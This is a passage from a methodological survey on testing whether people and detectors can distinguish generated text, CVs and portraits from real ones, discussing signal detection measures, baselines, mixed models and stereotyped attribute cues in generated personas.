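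### Turing's forecast and Turing's question

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. He meant this as a forecast of progress, not as the point at which a machine becomes indistinguishable from a person. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time can tell the two apart fairly often. Since Turing's interrogator compares two respondents, the score corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74 if the model for pairs applies. That is well over twice the margin in *BEAGLE*. An unbiased rater with that sensitivity would get about 64% of single items right.

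Turing's original question uses a different standard. It compares the machine with a man pretending to be a woman, so the target is the man's score, which might not be 50%. If interrogators unmask the man 60% of the time, a machine that they unmask 60% of the time does equally well.

Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran the man-imitates-woman game as a benchmark alongside the game with a machine, and set no time limit. Only one participant misidentified the language model, so Temtsin and colleagues call claims that such models pass the test premature. Their result differs sharply from that of Jones and Bergen, who used specially prompted models and short conversations.

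Researchers studying profiles usually check whether raters call generated and real items "real" equally often. This criterion works even if raters lean toward one answer. Raters who accept 80% of the real biographies and 80% of the generated ones are not telling them apart. When a test has equal numbers of each, accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so equal rates mean 50% accuracy and a d′ of 0.

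### One set of answers under every rule

The human test in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* shows how much the choice of rule matters. The paper's dataset, SynthPAI, consists of generated comments labeled with their invented writers' attributes. Two of the 40 raters judged each comment in the test. The real comments came from AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum.

Raters answered "generated" in 208 of 1,000 judgments on generated comments and in 170 of 1,000 judgments on real ones, so they were right 208 + 830 = 1,038 times in 2,000, or 51.9%. The z-values of the two rates are −0.81 and −0.95, which gives a d′ of about 0.14 and a c of about 0.88. The raters could barely tell the two kinds of comment apart. Their bias towards answering "human" lowered their score only slightly, since an unbiased rater with the same d′ would have scored about 53%.

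Whether 51.9% accuracy is significantly better than guessing at the 0.05 level depends on the test. Comparing 1,038 correct answers out of 2,000 with a fair coin gives a p of about 0.09, which is not significant, but comparing the two rates, 20.8% and 17.0%, gives a significant p of about 0.03.

The two tests disagree because they assume different amounts of chance variation. If raters answered by flipping a coin, the number of correct answers would vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 22. But these raters said "human" 81% of the time, and a strong leaning toward one answer reduces the variation. Raters who always said "human" would get exactly 1,000 right every time. For guessers who said "human" 81% of the time, the standard deviation would be about 17.5. The 38 extra correct answers are 1.7 standard deviations above chance if we assume coin flips, and 2.2 if we account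 for the leaning. The comparison of rates is the better test here because these raters were not choosing between the two answers with equal odds.

| Rule | SynthPAI result | Do raters fail to tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy close to 50% | 51.9% | Yes |
| No significant difference from 50% (coin test) | p ≈ 0.09 | Yes |
| 95% interval includes 50% (coin test) | 49.7% to 54.1% | Yes |
| Equivalence test on d′, margin ±0.3 | 90% interval 0.03 to 0.25 | Yes |
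| Equivalence test on d′, margin ±0.2 | 90% interval 0.03 to 0.25 | Not shown |
| Generated comments called human as often as real ones | 79.2% against 83.0%, p ≈ 0.03 | No |
| Accuracy no more than 70% | 51.9% | Yes |

The abstract's wording, that people "barely outperform random guessing", fits these figures better than the conclusion's claim that they are unable to distinguish the comments. Yukhymenko and colleagues also gave the task to two language models. GPT-4, which had written the comments, was right 53.3% of the time and Llama-3-70B 53.4%. Both had a d′ of about 0.2, so neither distinguished the comments much better than the human raters did.

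### Why repeated judgments need a different model

All these calculations for SynthPAI treat the 2,000 answers as independent, but each of the 40 raters gave 50 answers, and some people are better at the task than others. Three raters were right at least 65% of the time, while guessing would produce fewer than one such score on average. If raters' true accuracies had a standard deviation of five percentage points, we would expect two or three scores that high, and the p-value for the comparison of rates would rise from 0.03 to about 0.11.

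Rating the same item more than once causes the same problem. If a comment contains an odd phrase, both of its raters may notice it, so their answers are not fully independent. This is less of a concern for SynthPAI's test, which used 1,000 different comments, than for Joos and colleagues' study, which used six original posts.

Ignoring differences between items can change a conclusion. *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars* reports a first study whose results supported the hypotheses when the researchers averaged over the items, but not when their model allowed for differences between items. Later studies with more powerful designs supported the hypotheses under the stricter analysis. The evidence from the first study was therefore weaker than it looked, though its result was not necessarily false.

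Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, recommend combining signal detection theory with a mixed model, which estimates the average effect together with the variation between raters and between items. In its simplest form:

z(probability that rater i calls item j generated) = d′ᵢ × xⱼ − cᵢ + wⱼ

Here xⱼ is ½ for a generated item and −½ for a real one. Each rater has their own sensitivity d′ᵢ and leaning cᵢ, and wⱼ is the degree to which item j looks machine-made compared with others of its kind. The average of the d′ᵢ measures how well people like these raters separate items like these, and its confidence interval allows for the limited number of raters and items. Kramer and colleagues used a closely related model to predict whether each answer was correct.

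Researchers can also run the equivalence test on the average from a mixed model, as *SCOOTER* recommends, which can matter when a result is close. The standard error of d′ in *BEAGLE*, 0.087, is what 852 independent judgments would give, but each rater made about 12 of the judgments. If the true standard error were a tenth larger, the result would no longer pass the test.

For SynthPAI, a mixed model could strengthen or weaken the evidence that raters can tell the difference. Accounting for differences in ability between raters would widen the interval around d′. But some raters were probably much more inclined than others to say "generated", and pooling their answers tends to make d′ smaller than it is for a typical rater, so a mixed model could also raise the estimate.

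## What should a rater's score be compared with?

If raters are right 52% of the time, the generator may be very good, but the raters may also have been careless, or the task may have been too hard for anyone. Researchers separate these explanations by adding reference baselines, comparison conditions whose results they can predict.

| Baseline | Expected result | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
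| Guessing | 50% when two answers are equally likely | A score that sounds good but comes from luck |
| Real items that the generator never saw | The highest acceptance rate a generator can fairly aim for | A generator that passes by copying |
| Pairs of two real items | An even split | Raters who choose by something other than origin |
| Deliberately broken items | Raters reject most of them | Inattentive raters, or a test that cannot detect flaws |
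| An older or weaker generator | A score between those for broken items and the best generator | A test that detects only gross flaws |
| An automatic detector | Often above the human score | The belief that no difference exists because people see none |

### Guessing

Guessing alone can produce a high pass rate. In *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025), 300 crowd workers judged real and synthetic CVs, with about three workers per CV. At least one worker judged 442 of the 500 synthetic CVs (88%) to be real. If three people had tossed a coin for each CV, we would expect 87.5% of the CVs to get at least one "real" as well.

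The paper reports that the workers were 53% accurate, which is also close to guessing, but this doesn't fit the other figures. Workers recognised 52% of the real CVs and took 55% of the synthetic ones for real, so they identified only 45% of the synthetic ones correctly. Overall accuracy should then be between 45% and 52%.

Guessing can also determine the score a perfect program would get. *Colorful Image Colorization* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016) tested a program that adds colour to black-and-white photographs. Participants saw the original colour photograph next to the program's version for one second, then clicked on the one they thought had fake colours. The program fooled them in 32% of trials. This should be compared with 50%, because a program that reproduced the original colours exactly would leave participants guessing between two identical pictures. A few of the program's pictures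 fooled participants more than 50% of the time, often because the original photograph had odd colours and the program's were more typical.

### Real items

Raters rarely accept every real item, so a generator should not need 100% acceptance to pass. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) applies this idea to pictures of bad weather, judged by AI models. The researchers first showed the judges 40 real photographs of each weather condition. If the judges accept only 93.3% of real rain photographs, a generator with a 93% acceptance rate has almost no room to improve.

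How often raters accept real items as real depends on the fakes shown with them. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) points out that people recognise other people easily when the machines are poor, but mistake more people for machines as the machines improve. Researchers therefore need to measure this rate in the same test, with the same raters. A rate from an older study will probably be too high.

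Raters can't notice when a generator has copied a training photograph. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, had more than 1,000 paid participants judge pictures from 41 generators, and separately searched for copied training pictures. Most generators trained on CIFAR-10, a small and simple collection, reproduced some of its pictures almost exactly. The search found no conclusive evidence of exact copies from three larger collections, including one of faces. The search could not detect a generator that combines parts of several training pictures. Human ratings also don't measure variety. A generator that wrote the same convincing biography every time would fool raters who each read it once.

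A pair of real items checks the raters themselves. In the human study for *TRIG*, 24 participants made 4,800 comparisons of surface texture in pictures from eight generators and two separate sets of real photographs. With ties counted as half a win, both real sets scored well above 50% against all their opponents, and the generators scored near or below 50%. The comparison between the two real sets was a weak check, though. If participants saw every pairing of sources equally often, only about 107 comparisons were between the real sets, so a split of 59% to 41% could arise by chance.

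### Broken items and weaker generators

As attention checks, researchers include deliberately broken items that attentive raters should mostly reject. In one trial out of ten, Zhang and colleagues replaced the program's colours with those of a randomly chosen photograph. Participants caught 87% of these, so they understood the task and were paying attention. They were also sensitive to smaller differences, since an earlier colouring program fooled them in 18% of trials, a rival program in 27% and the new one in 32%. *GANalyze* (2019), a study of generated pictures, used the same kind of generator for its attention checks as for its test items, but started it from unusually extreme random numbers, which made the pictures look less real.

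*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested whether people could identify machine-written news articles. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from a news website, checked that the articles were not in the training data, and had models of different sizes write matching articles of about 200 words. A program selected and formatted the output so that nobody could pick the best examples. For each model, about 80 people in the United States judged whether a person or a machine had written each article.

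Another group judged articles from a deliberately bad control model, which was small, was given no example articles, and had extra randomness in its word choice. Participants were right 86% of the time with the control model, 76% with the smallest GPT-3 model, 55% with the second largest and 52% with the largest. The decline was uneven, with accuracy of 61% for the second-smallest model and 68% for the next one up. With articles of about 500 words, accuracy was 88% for the control model and 52% for the largest GPT-3 model.

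The control result makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for the 52%. However, different people judged the control articles, so the result shows what people recruited in the same way can do, but not whether the group judging GPT-3 tried equally hard. Participants spent longer reading the output of larger models, which suggests that they were making an effort. Near-random text is easy to spot, but the results for the intermediate models show that the test can also detect finer differences, such as that between 76% and 55% accuracy.

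The 52% is an average, and accuracy varied widely between articles. Participants were right 12% of the time about the most convincing GPT-3 article, which covered a split in the United Methodist Church, and 61% of the time about the least convincing. The average also excludes "I don't know" answers, which made up 7.8% of responses for the largest model and 3.6% for the control.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had the same people judge weak baselines and strong systems. Each interrogator played four games, and in one of them the machine was either ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, or GPT-4o with only brief instructions. Interrogators took ELIZA for the human in 23% of its games, so they were right in the other 77% and were clearly not guessing. GPT-4o did no better, at 21%. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ELIZA beat GPT-3.5 and some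 versions of GPT-4. A newer system is not always a stronger opponent, so researchers should measure how weak a baseline is before they rely on it.

### ProfileGen: real, artificial and scrambled CVs

The 2018 study by Paradise and colleagues is a good model for tests on profiles, although its generator, ProfileGen, is now of historical interest. ProfileGen used a Markov chain, which chose each job based only on the previous one. It had separate chains for 756 job titles and 380 types of education, because people often study and work at the same time. It then added employers, dates and tasks according to how common they were in the database, and kept a person's workplaces within reasonable distance of each other. The profiles had no portrait or biography.

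The study compared real, artificial and scrambled CVs. The researchers removed the real CVs from the database before building the chains, so the generator could not have copied them. The artificial CVs came from ProfileGen. To make the scrambled CVs, the researchers replaced the names, schools, degrees, employers and job titles in real CVs with random ones.

Seventy human-resources specialists each judged six pairs of CVs, two for each combination of real, artificial and scrambled. They knew that some CVs were artificial. For each pair, they chose the more realistic CV or said that both were equally realistic. Most of the database covered high-tech and engineering jobs, and 92.4% of the specialists had experience in those fields.

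According to the paper, the specialists failed to select the real CV over the scrambled one 12.86% of the time, and the artificial CV over the scrambled one 11.43% of the time. These figures seem to count only votes for the scrambled CV and leave out ties. The researchers coded each answer as 1, 0 or −1 and report an average of 0.507 over 140 judgments of real against scrambled CVs, so the real CV got 71 more votes than the scrambled one. If 12.86% (18 votes) went to the scrambled CV, then 89 went to the real one and 33 were ties, which reproduces the reported standard deviation of 0.712. The same calculation works for the artificial CVs.

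| Comparison | Votes for the first | Ties | Votes for the second | Score of the first, with ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real against scrambled | 89 | 33 | 18 | 75% |
| Artificial against scrambled | 90 | 34 | 16 | 76% |
| Real against artificial | not reported | not reported | not reported | about 51% |

The specialists therefore failed to prefer the real CV to the scrambled one in 36% of cases, not 13%. They could spot scrambled CVs, but not reliably. The scrambled job histories may still have looked plausible because most of the jobs came from the same few industries.

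For real against artificial, the paper gives a 95% interval of 42.49% to 59.61%, which also fits counting each tie as half a win. Paradise and colleagues conclude that experts were unable to distinguish the two, but the evidence is too weak to show this. The interval reaches almost 60%, so there could be a real preference, and the researchers did not set an equivalence margin in advance. The result would fail the margin of five percentage points that *TextSeal* used.

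The scrambled baseline also shows how insensitive the test was. A score of 75% in pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 1, even though the researchers had replaced nearly everything in the scrambled CVs. If the artificial CVs had a flaw a third as noticeable, the specialists would have preferred the real CV about 59% of the time, still inside the interval. The 140 judgments also cover only 40 different pairs, so the interval may be too narrow.

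The interval treats every judgment as a coin toss, but ties reduce the variation, which could favour the researchers. If half the answers were ties, the interval would shrink to roughly 45% to 57%. However, the paper contradicts itself about how common ties were. It reports that most experts found real and artificial CVs equally realistic, but it also gives a standard deviation of 1 for these answers, which is possible only if hardly anyone called a tie.

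The best evidence for ProfileGen is that raters chose its CVs over scrambled ones as often as they chose real CVs over scrambled ones. This comparison doesn't depend on raters seeing no difference, because they have to notice a flaw in the scrambled CV each time. It would not reveal subtler flaws that matter only when a real and an artificial CV are side by side.

### Automatic detectors

A program that analyses thousands of profiles could detect a small difference in average age that no recruiter could notice in a pair of CVs. Paradise and colleagues also compared 10,000 artificial profiles with the real database. The average age was 33.1 in the artificial set and 33.8 in the real one, and ages varied more in the artificial set. The paper reports that the difference in average age was not significant, but with sets of this size it is about seven standard errors.

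When a detector succeeds where people fail, there is a difference that people miss. In *Identifying Automatically Generated Headlines using Transformers* (2020), a classifier based on the language model BERT recognised GPT-2's headlines with 85.7% accuracy. People scored about 35 percentage points lower, which is close to guessing. For images, *AI-Generated Images* (2026) cites a human accuracy of 61% and says that the best detectors do much better.

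A detector may pick up traces that no viewer could see, such as statistical patterns in the pixels. These traces matter to a platform that screens uploads, but they don't mean a portrait looks wrong. The detector also needs to be tested on items it has not seen before, just as the generator does.

A detector's failure is weaker evidence, because a better detector might succeed. For example, the two language models that barely beat guessing on the SynthPAI comments had no training for that task.

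### Vision-language models and young adults

Vision-language models, general-purpose AI systems that take pictures and text as input, are now good enough to serve as automatic baselines for portraits. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 of these models the same task that 1,667 adults had done in an earlier study. The task used 198 portraits: 66 real photographs and two AI versions of each, one by ChatGPT-4o and one by Google's Imagen 3. People and models first saw four labelled examples, then judged one portrait at a time. The researchers weighted the models' scores to match the human sessions, in which half of the portraits were real.

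The best of the 14 models tested in June 2026 scored 87.1%, about the same as adults in their twenties and thirties. Two models released by July were better than people in their twenties at telling real portraits from generated ones. The table also includes the weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, whose d′ comes from its reported error rates.

| Rater | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) | Average confidence minus accuracy |
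|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in their twenties | 88.5% | 2.33 | about 0 | not comparable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 3.13 | 0.44 | +0.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | 3.41 | −0.97 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | about 1.1 | 1.45 | +29 points |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest sensitivity but scored about the same as young adults. It correctly labelled all 132 generated portraits but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated. With the same sensitivity (d′) and no bias, it would have scored about 96%. Llama 4 Maverick had the opposite bias and labelled almost everything real.

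The choice of baseline model matters a great deal. A researcher who used only Llama 4 Maverick as a baseline might conclude that the portraits were nearly indistinguishable from photographs, even though adults of all ages were right 85% of the time on average.

The paper's title says that models have not overtaken people's "calibration", which here mostly means response bias. People of every age leaned towards neither answer, while the models' c ranged from −1.10 to 1.45. Calibration more often means that stated confidence matches accuracy, and the newer models did well by that measure. Most of the June models were overconfident, and many were about as confident when wrong as when right. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost equalled its accuracy, and it was 8.5 points more confident when right than when wrong. People can't be compared directly with the models on this measure, because they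 rated their confidence only once, at the end. Those who felt more confident tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.38).

Models are less stable than a fixed baseline should be. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test five times with different labelled examples, a model changed its answer at least once for about a quarter of the portraits, on average. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% over the five runs but fell to 84.5% in one of them. Some of this variation is random, since two OpenAI models from the June group changed 9% to 12% of their answers with an identical prompt. A study that uses a model as a baseline should therefore report several runs.

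Some models may also have had an unfair advantage from seeing the images during training. The real photographs come from a public collection, and the test portraits have been online since August 2025.

The models' explanations are a poor guide to which features distinguish generated portraits from real ones. When models called a portrait too smooth, their accuracy was 24 percentage points higher than usual if the portrait was generated and 78 points lower if it was real. They apparently used the phrase to justify the answer "AI", whether or not the portrait was generated.

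## What does asking raters to guess a person's attributes show?

In an attribute-guessing task, raters read a profile or a set of posts and guess facts about the person, such as sex, age, occupation or home city, and researchers count how often they are right. The score shows whether generated text contains the clues people use to infer such facts about a stranger. This is worth testing separately because a reader can accept a biography as human-written and still have no idea what kind of person wrote it.

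### How the task works

In *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) showed each rater 20 tweets by one Twitter user, with links and user names masked so they wouldn't give the answer away. The rater guessed either the user's gender or the user's age in years, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a tenth of the tasks, the tweets stated the answer outright. The researchers excluded 28 people who missed a stated answer twice.

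The researchers then compare each guess with the facts. For a generated profile, these are the seeded attributes, the list from which the generator built the person. For a real person, the source of the facts varies by study. Flekova and colleagues used what the users had reported about themselves. For *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, a Dutch study, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) had annotators work out each user's sex and age from tweets and from pages on sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) labelled 520 Reddit profiles themselves, so a guess counts as correct if it agrees with the researchers' own reading of the comments.

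Guesses about sex are easy to score, but other attributes need a scoring rule. Staab and colleagues counted a guessed age as correct if it was within five years of the real one. They put true but vague answers, such as "Ohio" for someone from Cleveland, in a separate category. Flekova and colleagues measured how many years off each age guess was.

Confidence ratings help to distinguish informed guesses from blind ones. Flekova and colleagues' raters gave an average confidence of 3.47 when they guessed gender correctly and 2.84 when they guessed wrong. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), GPT-4 showed the same pattern when it profiled real Reddit users, with accuracy rising from 85% at the lowest confidence level to 100% at the two highest.

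### What to compare the score with

With *k* possible answers, a random guesser is right 1/*k* of the time, but this is the wrong baseline unless all the answers are equally common. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) describes a program that sorted bloggers into three age groups with 76.1% accuracy. Random guessing would give 33.3%, but always naming the most common group would give 42.7%, so a rater could beat random guessing without learning anything from the blogs. When raters guess an age in years, the equivalent baseline is guessing the average age every time.

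Agreement between labellers shows how clearly a text reveals a person's attributes. In Staab and colleagues' study, two of the labellers independently labelled about a quarter of the data and agreed on 222 of 246 attributes (90%). GPT-4 matched 85.5% of the labels in the whole dataset but 92.7% of those 222, so some of its apparent mistakes were probably due to debatable labels.

The most important comparison is with the same raters' guesses about real profiles, given the same amount of text and scored the same way, because people often guess wrong about real strangers. Flekova and colleagues' raters were right about gender 75.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% for always answering "female". The majority vote of nine raters was right 85.8% of the time, so researchers should pool the same number of raters for real and generated profiles. Age was much harder to guess. A single rater was off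 by 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.6 years for always guessing the average age. Raters also underestimated older users' ages.

Nguyen and colleagues used an online game to collect 41,989 guesses about 200 Dutch Twitter users. Players who made at least seven guesses were right about gender 71% of the time on average, and the majority vote was right for 84% of users. Some users wrote in ways that players associated with the other gender. For example, 77% of 181 players took a 16-year-old boy for female. He used heart symbols and talked mostly with female friends.

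Raters can tell even less about a writer from short texts. In *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* (2020), three volunteers read 300 reviews by people whose user names signalled a gender. They could not agree on the writer's gender in 55 cases, and judged only 18 writers "definitely male".

### Equal, higher and lower scores

If raters guess a person's attributes equally well from real and generated profiles, the generated text probably conveys social cues about as well as real text does. Higher accuracy on generated profiles suggests stereotyping, and lower accuracy suggests that cues are missing or contradict each other.

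In an example with invented figures, raters sort 200 real profiles and 200 profiles from each of three generators into four age groups. In each set, the largest group is people aged 18 to 29, who make up 40%.

| Profiles (invented figures) | Raters right | Gain over always guessing "18 to 29" |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 55% | 15 points |
| Generator A | 54% | 14 points |
| Generator B | 75% | 35 points |
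| Generator C | 42% | 2 points |

Generator A looks realistic, but one judgment per profile is too few to claim that it is equivalent to the real set. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 points below the real set to 9 points above.

Raters guessed the attributes of Generator B's people more easily than those of real people. B may rely on stereotypes, such as having every young person write "lol" and every older person garden. Its people may also state their age outright more often than real people do, so researchers should check for this before blaming stereotypes.

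Generator C's profiles give raters almost no information about the person's attributes, although the raters' accuracy looks good against the 25% expected from random guessing. If the raters' wrong answers are scattered, the cues are probably missing, but if most raters give the same wrong answer, the cues are misleading, as when a pensioner writes like a student.

Raters' average accuracy can also be the same for generated and real profiles even when the generator has two opposite faults. Suppose raters guess age correctly for 55% of real profiles. If a generator made half its people caricatures, whose age raters guessed correctly 70% of the time, and gave the other half no cues, so that raters guessed the most common age group and were right 40% of the time, the average would also be 55%. Researchers can catch this by checking how many raters are right about each profile. Nguyen and colleagues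 found that real users ranged from those nearly everyone guessed correctly to those most people guessed wrong.

### SynthPAI's attribute labels

SynthPAI, the dataset from *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, is the closest thing to such a study of generated profiles. Each of its 300 invented people has eight attributes: age, sex, income level, location, birthplace, education, occupation and relationship status. GPT-4 also described how each person would probably write online. Language-model agents played these people and wrote 7,823 comments in 103 discussion threads. The agents were instructed to let the comments strongly reflect the person without stating the attributes outright.

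GPT-4 tagged each comment with any attributes a reader could infer from it. A human labeller reviewed every comment, corrected the tags and added others. When the researchers combined the labels for each person, the human labels matched the seeded attributes 83% of the time.

This doesn't measure how well ordinary readers would do. The labeller was not a recruited member of the public, and worked from the suggestions of the model that had invented the people. The labeller could also skip attributes, whereas Flekova and colleagues' raters had to answer for every user. The researchers kept only the labels that matched the seeds, which left 1,110 of a possible 2,400. If those are 83% of the labels given, the labeller answered for only about 1,340 attributes, a little over half. The final dataset has a label for sex for 141 of the 300 people, and for birthplace for only 36.

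GPT-4's tags agreed with the human labels 76% of the time. In a separate experiment in the same paper, GPT-4 read all of a person's comments without seeing any labels and guessed the person's attributes. It was also right 76% of the time, the best result of 18 models. Across models, accuracy was about ten points lower than on Staab and colleagues' real Reddit profiles.

| Attribute | GPT-4 on real Reddit profiles | GPT-4 on SynthPAI | Difference in points |
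|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | −5.0 |
| Birthplace | 92.7% | 88.0% | −4.7 |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | −12.3 |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% | −6.2 |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | −8.9 |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | +2.3 |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | +5.2 |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% | +4.2 |

The agents' instructions explain at least part of the lower score, which would normally suggest missing cues. Yukhymenko and colleagues point out that real people sometimes mention their age, income and city in a single post, which the agents were not supposed to do. They found that indirect clues looked about equally hard to read in both datasets.

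The three attributes that GPT-4 guessed better on SynthPAI all concern work and schooling. With this many labels, the gains could be chance, but the way GPT-4 invented the people might also have contributed. Its prompt asked for people whose age, education, occupation, income and other details "match well", so a reader who works out someone's job can guess much of the rest. Such guesses can work even without a writing sample. When Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few fields from US census records, such as occupation and area, it predicted others, including income and sex, noticeably better than always naming the most common category.

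Neither dataset can show how well models infer the attributes of people whose writing suggests the wrong ones. If a real Reddit user had misled Staab and colleagues' labellers, the wrong label would have counted as the truth. The SynthPAI researchers removed every label that contradicted the seed, which also removed the cases in which a human reader had misjudged an invented person.

### Personas that overstate who they are

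Language models often emphasize a person's background more than real people do when describing themselves. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 people in the United States six open questions, such as "Please describe yourself". They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions in the role of people with matching demographics, producing 1,512 personas. The generated personas of Hispanic people stood out for words such as "heritage", "roots" and "abuela" (grandmother). The human participants of every ethnic group mostly wrote about work, family, time and other people.

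Generated personas also varied less within a group. On a measure of how much texts differ in meaning, generated Asian personas scored 1.11 and Asian participants 1.86. The gap was much smaller for White people, at 1.68 against 1.92. These figures come from prompts that mentioned only race, but the words still stood out when the prompt also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

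A rater would probably find it easier to guess ethnicity from these personas than from the participants' own descriptions, but the researchers did not test this. The comparison is also somewhat uneven because the prompts told the models which race to write as, while the participants could describe themselves however they liked. A person asked to write "as a Hispanic woman" might mention her grandmother too. Still, people who generate profiles often use prompts like these, so the exaggeration matters in practice.

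Stereotypes can also enter through the combination of facts in a profile. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared more than a million profiles of US workers in 41 occupations, generated by four models, with official labour statistics. White workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points on average and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 and Asian workers by 12. All four models made nearly every housekeeper Hispanic.

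A rater who guessed "Hispanic" for every housekeeper would therefore almost always be right about these profiles, but less often about real housekeepers. The rater could get this high score without reading the biographies, so it would not be evidence about them. Researchers can allow for this by comparing raters' scores with a stricter baseline, the score from guessing each attribute from the job title alone.

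### Labelling skin tone before judging realism

Generated portraits raise a different problem, because they show no real person whose skin tone or age could be checked. *Are GANs Biased?* (Guo, Zhu and Huang, 2022) used the majority opinion of crowd workers instead. After a training session, three workers labelled the skin tone of each of 200 real and 200 StyleGAN2 faces as lighter or darker. In a separate task, five workers judged whether each face was real. The researchers then compared how often generated faces in each skin-tone group were judged real, and the result varied with the pay and the extra questions in the task.

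The labelling step mattered because the researchers' impressions of skin tone were not reliable enough. They had picked equal numbers of lighter and darker faces, but the workers labelled 64% of the faces as lighter. The researchers and workers disagreed about 66 faces, often because the skin tone was borderline or the lighting uneven.

Asking about an attribute during the realism task may change the answers. In one version, workers also named the eye colour as an attention check. They accepted 41% of the generated darker faces as real, compared with 29% without that question. At triple the pay, the figures were 37% with the question and 33% without it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Using separate tasks, as Guo and colleagues did for skin tone, is safer.

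### Passing one task and failing the other

There is little direct evidence on how well people guess attributes from generated profiles. The large human studies used real tweets, SynthPAI's labels come from a labeller working with a model's suggestions, and the research on stereotyped personas analysed the text without raters. None of these studies asked the same ordinary readers to describe the people behind both real and generated profiles.

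Correct guesses about a person's attributes would not show that the profile seems real. A biography that opens with its owner's age, job and home town makes those attributes easy to guess, however mechanical it sounds. A comment can also seem real without revealing much about its author, because a bland remark gives the reader no reason to doubt it. Raters could barely tell SynthPAI's comments from real ones, yet the labellers found something to infer in only about 8% of cases across all the comments and all eight attributes.

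Stereotyping could help a profile pass as real. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research on image search in which people sometimes rated stereotypical pictures of workers as higher quality because the pictures matched their expectations. A rater who judges profiles the same way might accept a stereotyped fake and reject a real person whose writing doesn't fit the stereotype.

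## Can people recognise generated biographies and personal statements?

The main evidence on short biographies comes from Jakesch and colleagues, who ran six experiments with 4,600 participants and 7,600 self-descriptions. The experiments covered three settings in which readers decide whether to trust a stranger: freelancer profiles on the job platform Guru, dating profiles on OkCupid, and host profiles on Airbnb. Users of these sites wrote some of the texts, and language models wrote the rest.

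The models are old by late-2026 standards. Jakesch and colleagues used GPT-2 for the Airbnb texts and a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 for the others. They first trained each model further on between 28,890 and 59,940 real texts from the same site, so that it learned to write like the site's ordinary users. Someone who asks a chat assistant for a biography today usually skips this step and gets text in the assistant's usual style.

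In the three main experiments, participants knew that an AI system had written some of the profiles. Each participant read either 16 Airbnb texts of 30 to 60 words or 12 texts of 60 to 90 words from one of the other sites. Half of the texts were generated. Participants rated each text on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". The researchers counted "not sure" and the two AI answers as suspicion.

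Participants were right about the Airbnb texts 52.2% of the time. Accuracy on texts from the other two sites was also between 50% and 52%, even with the rewards and feedback described earlier. Participants over 50 did slightly better than younger ones (53% against 51%). Neither technical knowledge nor spending longer on a text made a difference.

Readers of Airbnb texts could detect generated ones slightly better than chance, although Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people are unable to do so. In their study, 2,000 people judged 16 texts each with 52.2% accuracy, which is too far above 50% to be luck with that many judgments. That accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.1, which is too low to help anyone decide whether to book a room.

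### Cues that point the wrong way

Participants agreed with one another slightly more than they would have by guessing at random. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.07. Since this agreement didn't lead to correct answers, participants must have shared some mistaken ideas about how machines write.

Halfway through, the researchers asked participants to explain one of their judgments. Content came up in 40% of the explanations, grammar in 28% and tone in 24%. Participants took family details, first-person speech and a warm tone as signs of a human. One judged a text human because the writer mentioned travelling with his wife and son. Participants disagreed about grammatical mistakes, which some attributed to a machine's poor writing and others to human error.

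People often misreport what swayed them, so the researchers also measured about 180 features of the texts and fitted two statistical models to the most useful ones. One model predicted which texts participants would suspect were generated, and the other predicted which texts actually were.

| Cue in the text | Odds that participants suspected AI | Odds that the text was generated |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 8% higher | 47% higher |
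| Grammatical mistakes | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Rare word pairs | 4% higher | 33% lower |
| Long words | 3% higher | 22% lower |
| Contractions, such as "I'm" | 5% lower | 13% higher |
| Family words | 9% lower | no clear difference |
| First-person pronouns | 7.5% lower | no clear difference |

Both columns measure each cue in the same way, so the figures within a row can be compared. Repetition was a good clue, but participants gave it little weight. They treated mistakes, rare word pairs and long words as signs of a machine, although all three were more common in human writing. The language models' settings probably explain why rare word pairs were less common in generated text. The researchers excluded the least likely words at each step for GPT-2 and made GPT-3 favour likely ones, so both models produced fewer rare pairs than people do.

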